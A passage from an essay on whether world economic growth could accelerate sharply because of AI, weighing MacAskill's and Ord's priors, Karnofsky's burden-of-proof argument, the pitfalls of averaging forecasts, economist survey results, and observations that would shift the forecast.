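To raise the probability that this is the most influential century from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By comparison, MacAskill said a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies the odds by about three. He also pointed out that people at the birth of Christianity, in the Reformation and during the world wars might have had seemingly good evidence that their own time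 was decisive. If such evidence appears in one ordinary century in a hundred, it multiplies the odds by no more than 100, which raises the probability to about 1 in 1,000 at most. His own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%.

MacAskill's prior can't be applied to growth, though his conclusion may be right about influence. The prior relies on only one century being the most influential, and any number of centuries can contain an acceleration. If large accelerations came only once in 100,000 centuries, the chance of one in the last twenty would have been 0.02%, yet at least one happened. An acceleration also need not make a century influential in MacAskill's sense, which depends on how much good an extra donation can do. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his later paper, a dollar earning 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, so an altruist might do better to wait,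 but this doesn't affect whether growth will speed up.

Christiano says his reading of history leads him to mostly dismiss the argument that this century is obviously not the most important because most centuries aren't. Growth has changed so much, and so recently, that he doesn't treat this century as a random draw from a long uniform series. MacAskill also lists unusually fast growth, and the prospect of still faster growth, among the reasons to raise his very low starting estimate, but he and Christiano disagree about how far to raise it.

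The philosopher Toby Ord objected that MacAskill's conclusion comes mostly from his prior. Ord thought a century's chance of being the decisive one should decline over time, because a decisive event such as extinction can happen only once. Applying the rule of succession to 2,000 centuries of human history, he got a chance of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. He then counted lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the same rule gives the next century a chance of about 5%.

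MacAskill answered that Ord was calculating something else, the chance that a decisive event happens, and that the rule depends heavily on when the count begins. Ord also conceded that his prior makes it very surprising that no such event has happened yet. A reader of the exchange drew a distinction that is more useful for growth forecasts, between predicting when something first happens and predicting when it reaches its maximum. For example, the first year in which anyone was called Steve differs from the year with the most Steves. A forecast of renewed acceleration is about the next event of its kind, so a prior about maximums is the wrong one.

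The philosophical dispute continued in academic journals, where Mogensen's *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) criticised both of MacAskill's main arguments and found unresolved ambiguities in his definition of influence.

Part of MacAskill's argument does apply to growth forecasts. He compares believing that we live at the most important time to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order, which should make the dealer suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, someone who concludes that growth is about to explode should check whether they made a mistake or were swayed by the appeal of living in interesting times. This is a reason to lower a probability of 90%, but a poor reason to lower one of 15%, which doesn't imply anything so remarkable.

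### How strong the evidence needs to be

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers the reaction that such forecasts are too wild to accept without extremely good evidence. He thinks people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes the claim look unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain how the company differs from the many other start-ups whose founders expected the same. The comparison provides a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to raise it enough to accept the claim.

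The burden of proof varies greatly with the comparison used. Karnofsky calculates that if people have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, and have as long ahead of them, a given century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If he instead assumes that people will start a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next 100,000 years, the chance that it happens in a given century is about 1 in 1,000. This is still far below his estimate of 15% to 30%, and he accepts that he needs more evidence to justify the difference.

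For growth, the usual comparison is with the last two centuries, when the world economy grew by a few percent a year. Karnofsky finds this comparison reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. He considers it much weaker over longer periods, because growth has mostly accelerated over economic history. In an earlier Cold Takes note, he said this argument would also work, a little less well, if growth came in separate modes. Either way, growth has changed greatly before, so a forecast that it will change again needs only ordinary evidence.

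Karnofsky's reply is convincing against someone who thinks a change is nearly impossible, but it doesn't address the view that growth changed greatly in a one-off transition and is unlikely to do so again. It also doesn't establish that this century is the most important. As one reader told him, an AI revolution as large as the Industrial Revolution might be one of several still to come.

Karnofsky also cites an Open Philanthropy report that estimates when people will build artificial general intelligence. It uses only how long they have been trying, how much effort they have put in and their lack of success by 2021. The best estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100 (with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100). Multiplying the 20% by Davidson's estimate of a more than one-in-three chance that such AI would cause explosive growth gives at least about 7% by 2100. This is close to the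 10% in the worked example, though it concerns much faster growth. The agreement is partly luck, and the estimate leaves out everything that has happened in AI since 2021. Karnofsky, using more knowledge of the technology, put the chance of AI able to automate scientific and technological progress by 2100 at about two-thirds.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not as disagreements about the technologies. This fits the growth debate well, since Garfinkel and Christiano differ mainly over how much weight to give a simple model relative to historians' accounts of the Industrial Revolution. But evidence can narrow such disagreements, so calling them subjective goes too far if it implies otherwise. In the worked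 example, one historical event brought two forecasters who had disagreed by a factor of four much closer together.

### Why an average is misleading

A forecaster who accepts "maybe, maybe not" has to be careful about summarising it as an average. Roodman pointed out in his response to Garfinkel that his own random hyperbolic model makes the average of future output infinite. Combining a conventional forecast of stagnation with even a tiny weight on that model makes the overall average infinite too.

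The problem remains if output stays finite. Take the conventional forecast, in which GWP rises 5.5-fold in 75 years, and suppose there is a small chance that 35 of those years bring growth of 30% a year. That would raise output about 10,000-fold. The table combines the two forecasts:

| Chance of the explosive path | Average output in 75 years (today = 1) | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
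| 0 | 7 | 5.5 | 13 |
| 1% | 107 | 5.6 | 14 |
| 5% | 507 | 5.8 | 17 |
| 13% | 1,306 | 6.3 | 10,000 |

A 1% chance of the explosive path multiplies average projected output by 15 but barely changes the median. Raising that chance to 2% would nearly double the average, although nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance using the historical record. The average of 107 times present output also describes neither future well, since output would probably be between 3 and 14 times its present level, or else about 10,000 times.

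Medians and ranges are therefore better summaries, but they respond too little to unlikely extremes. A 13% chance of a large acceleration barely changes the median, and the 90th percentile doesn't reflect the acceleration until its probability reaches 10%, when it jumps. The clearest report gives the median and range for growth without a large acceleration, and separately gives the probability of one.

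Some decisions depend on unlikely outcomes, so a median isn't enough for them. But an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. If each doubling of output is equally valuable, a 1% chance of the explosive path is worth about as much as an 8% rise in output on the conventional path. By that measure, explosive growth deserves attention but doesn't outweigh every other consideration.

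### What surveys add

Surveys that report medians have the same limitation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median forecast of 2.5% a year for US growth, but this doesn't show that respondents reject "maybe, maybe not". In the table above, a 13% chance of explosive growth raises the median growth rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so we can infer very little from the median about how likely respondents think a large acceleration is.

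The forecasts that assume fast progress in AI are more informative. The researchers described three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, shortens research projects from years to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

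The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, slightly below the roughly 4% expected by the experts as a whole. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 55% and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. All three changes would be large, but the researchers note that each has a precedent.

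The median economist therefore doesn't expect growth to reach 6% by 2050, even with machines that outperform people at most tasks. This is evidence against being confident that growth will accelerate again. It is weaker evidence against a 10% or 20% chance of acceleration by 2100, because many respondents could hold that view without affecting the median, and because the survey's forecasts end 50 years earlier. Economists also considered a much wider range of outcomes plausible in the rapid scenario. In their general forecasts, they cited historical base rates, slow adoption, ageing populations, policy responses and infrastructure shortages. Relying on historical base rates means assuming that the future will be like the recent past, so the forecasts rest partly on the assumption in dispute.

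Published estimates vary much more than the survey medians do. The survey paper cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and OECD estimates of 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries that use AI heavily. It also cites a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year once AI can do what most workers do. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI arrives that can broadly replace human workers.

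The researchers also measured what caused the disagreement in their survey, and most of it about the long run appeared to concern what very capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that disagreement about AI's economic effects comes mainly from different views of how fast AI will improve. The finding complicates Christiano's advice to look at technology. Faster progress in AI makes the rapid scenario more likely, but it won't change the mind of someone who expects growth of 3.5% even in that scenario.

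### What would change the forecast

On its own, "maybe, maybe not" is empty because it is compatible with anything that happens, but a forecaster can attach it to an event with a threshold and a date. The event used so far is the start, before 2100, of at least ten years in which world output grows by 6% a year or more. The 6% should be an average over the ten years, and recoveries from disasters shouldn't count. If a war halved world output, for example, ten years of 6% growth would raise it by 79% and still leave it below its old level.

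A forecast of between 10% and 40% for that event is informative, because a forecaster who holds it should refuse bets that make sense only if the chance is under 5%, and also bets that make sense only if it is over 90%. Elsewhere, Christiano once gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, which he defined precisely as world output doubling within one year without first having doubled within four years.

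Waiting is a slow way to test the forecast. If growth stays steady until 2050, the 13% in the worked example falls only to about 12%. If it stays steady until 2100, the chance for the following century is still 11%. Other observations would be much more informative:

| Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| World growth averages over 4% a year for a decade ending by 2040, apart from any recovery | Up |
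| Mostly automated industries make up 10% of world output and double every two years or faster | Up sharply |
| AI meets the survey's rapid description, and US growth stays below 3% for the next ten years | Down sharply |
| The number of researchers, counting both people and machines, stops growing by 2050 | Down |

According to the World Bank figures given earlier, no decade since the 1960s has met the first condition. The second condition comes from Christiano's description of how AI might affect growth. An automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two would add about 5 percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about 10 points a year or two later. People would be able to see it growing while it was still too small to affect GWP much, so they could have several years' warning.

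The size of each change depends on how much more or less likely the observation is if a large acceleration is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a decade of growth above 4% is five times as likely if one is coming. Observing such a decade would then raise a forecast of 10% to 36%. Suppose instead that ten years of ordinary growth after AI surpasses people at most tasks is only a quarter as likely. Observing that would lower the 10% forecast to about 3%, and the recent-past prior would be a reasonable position again.
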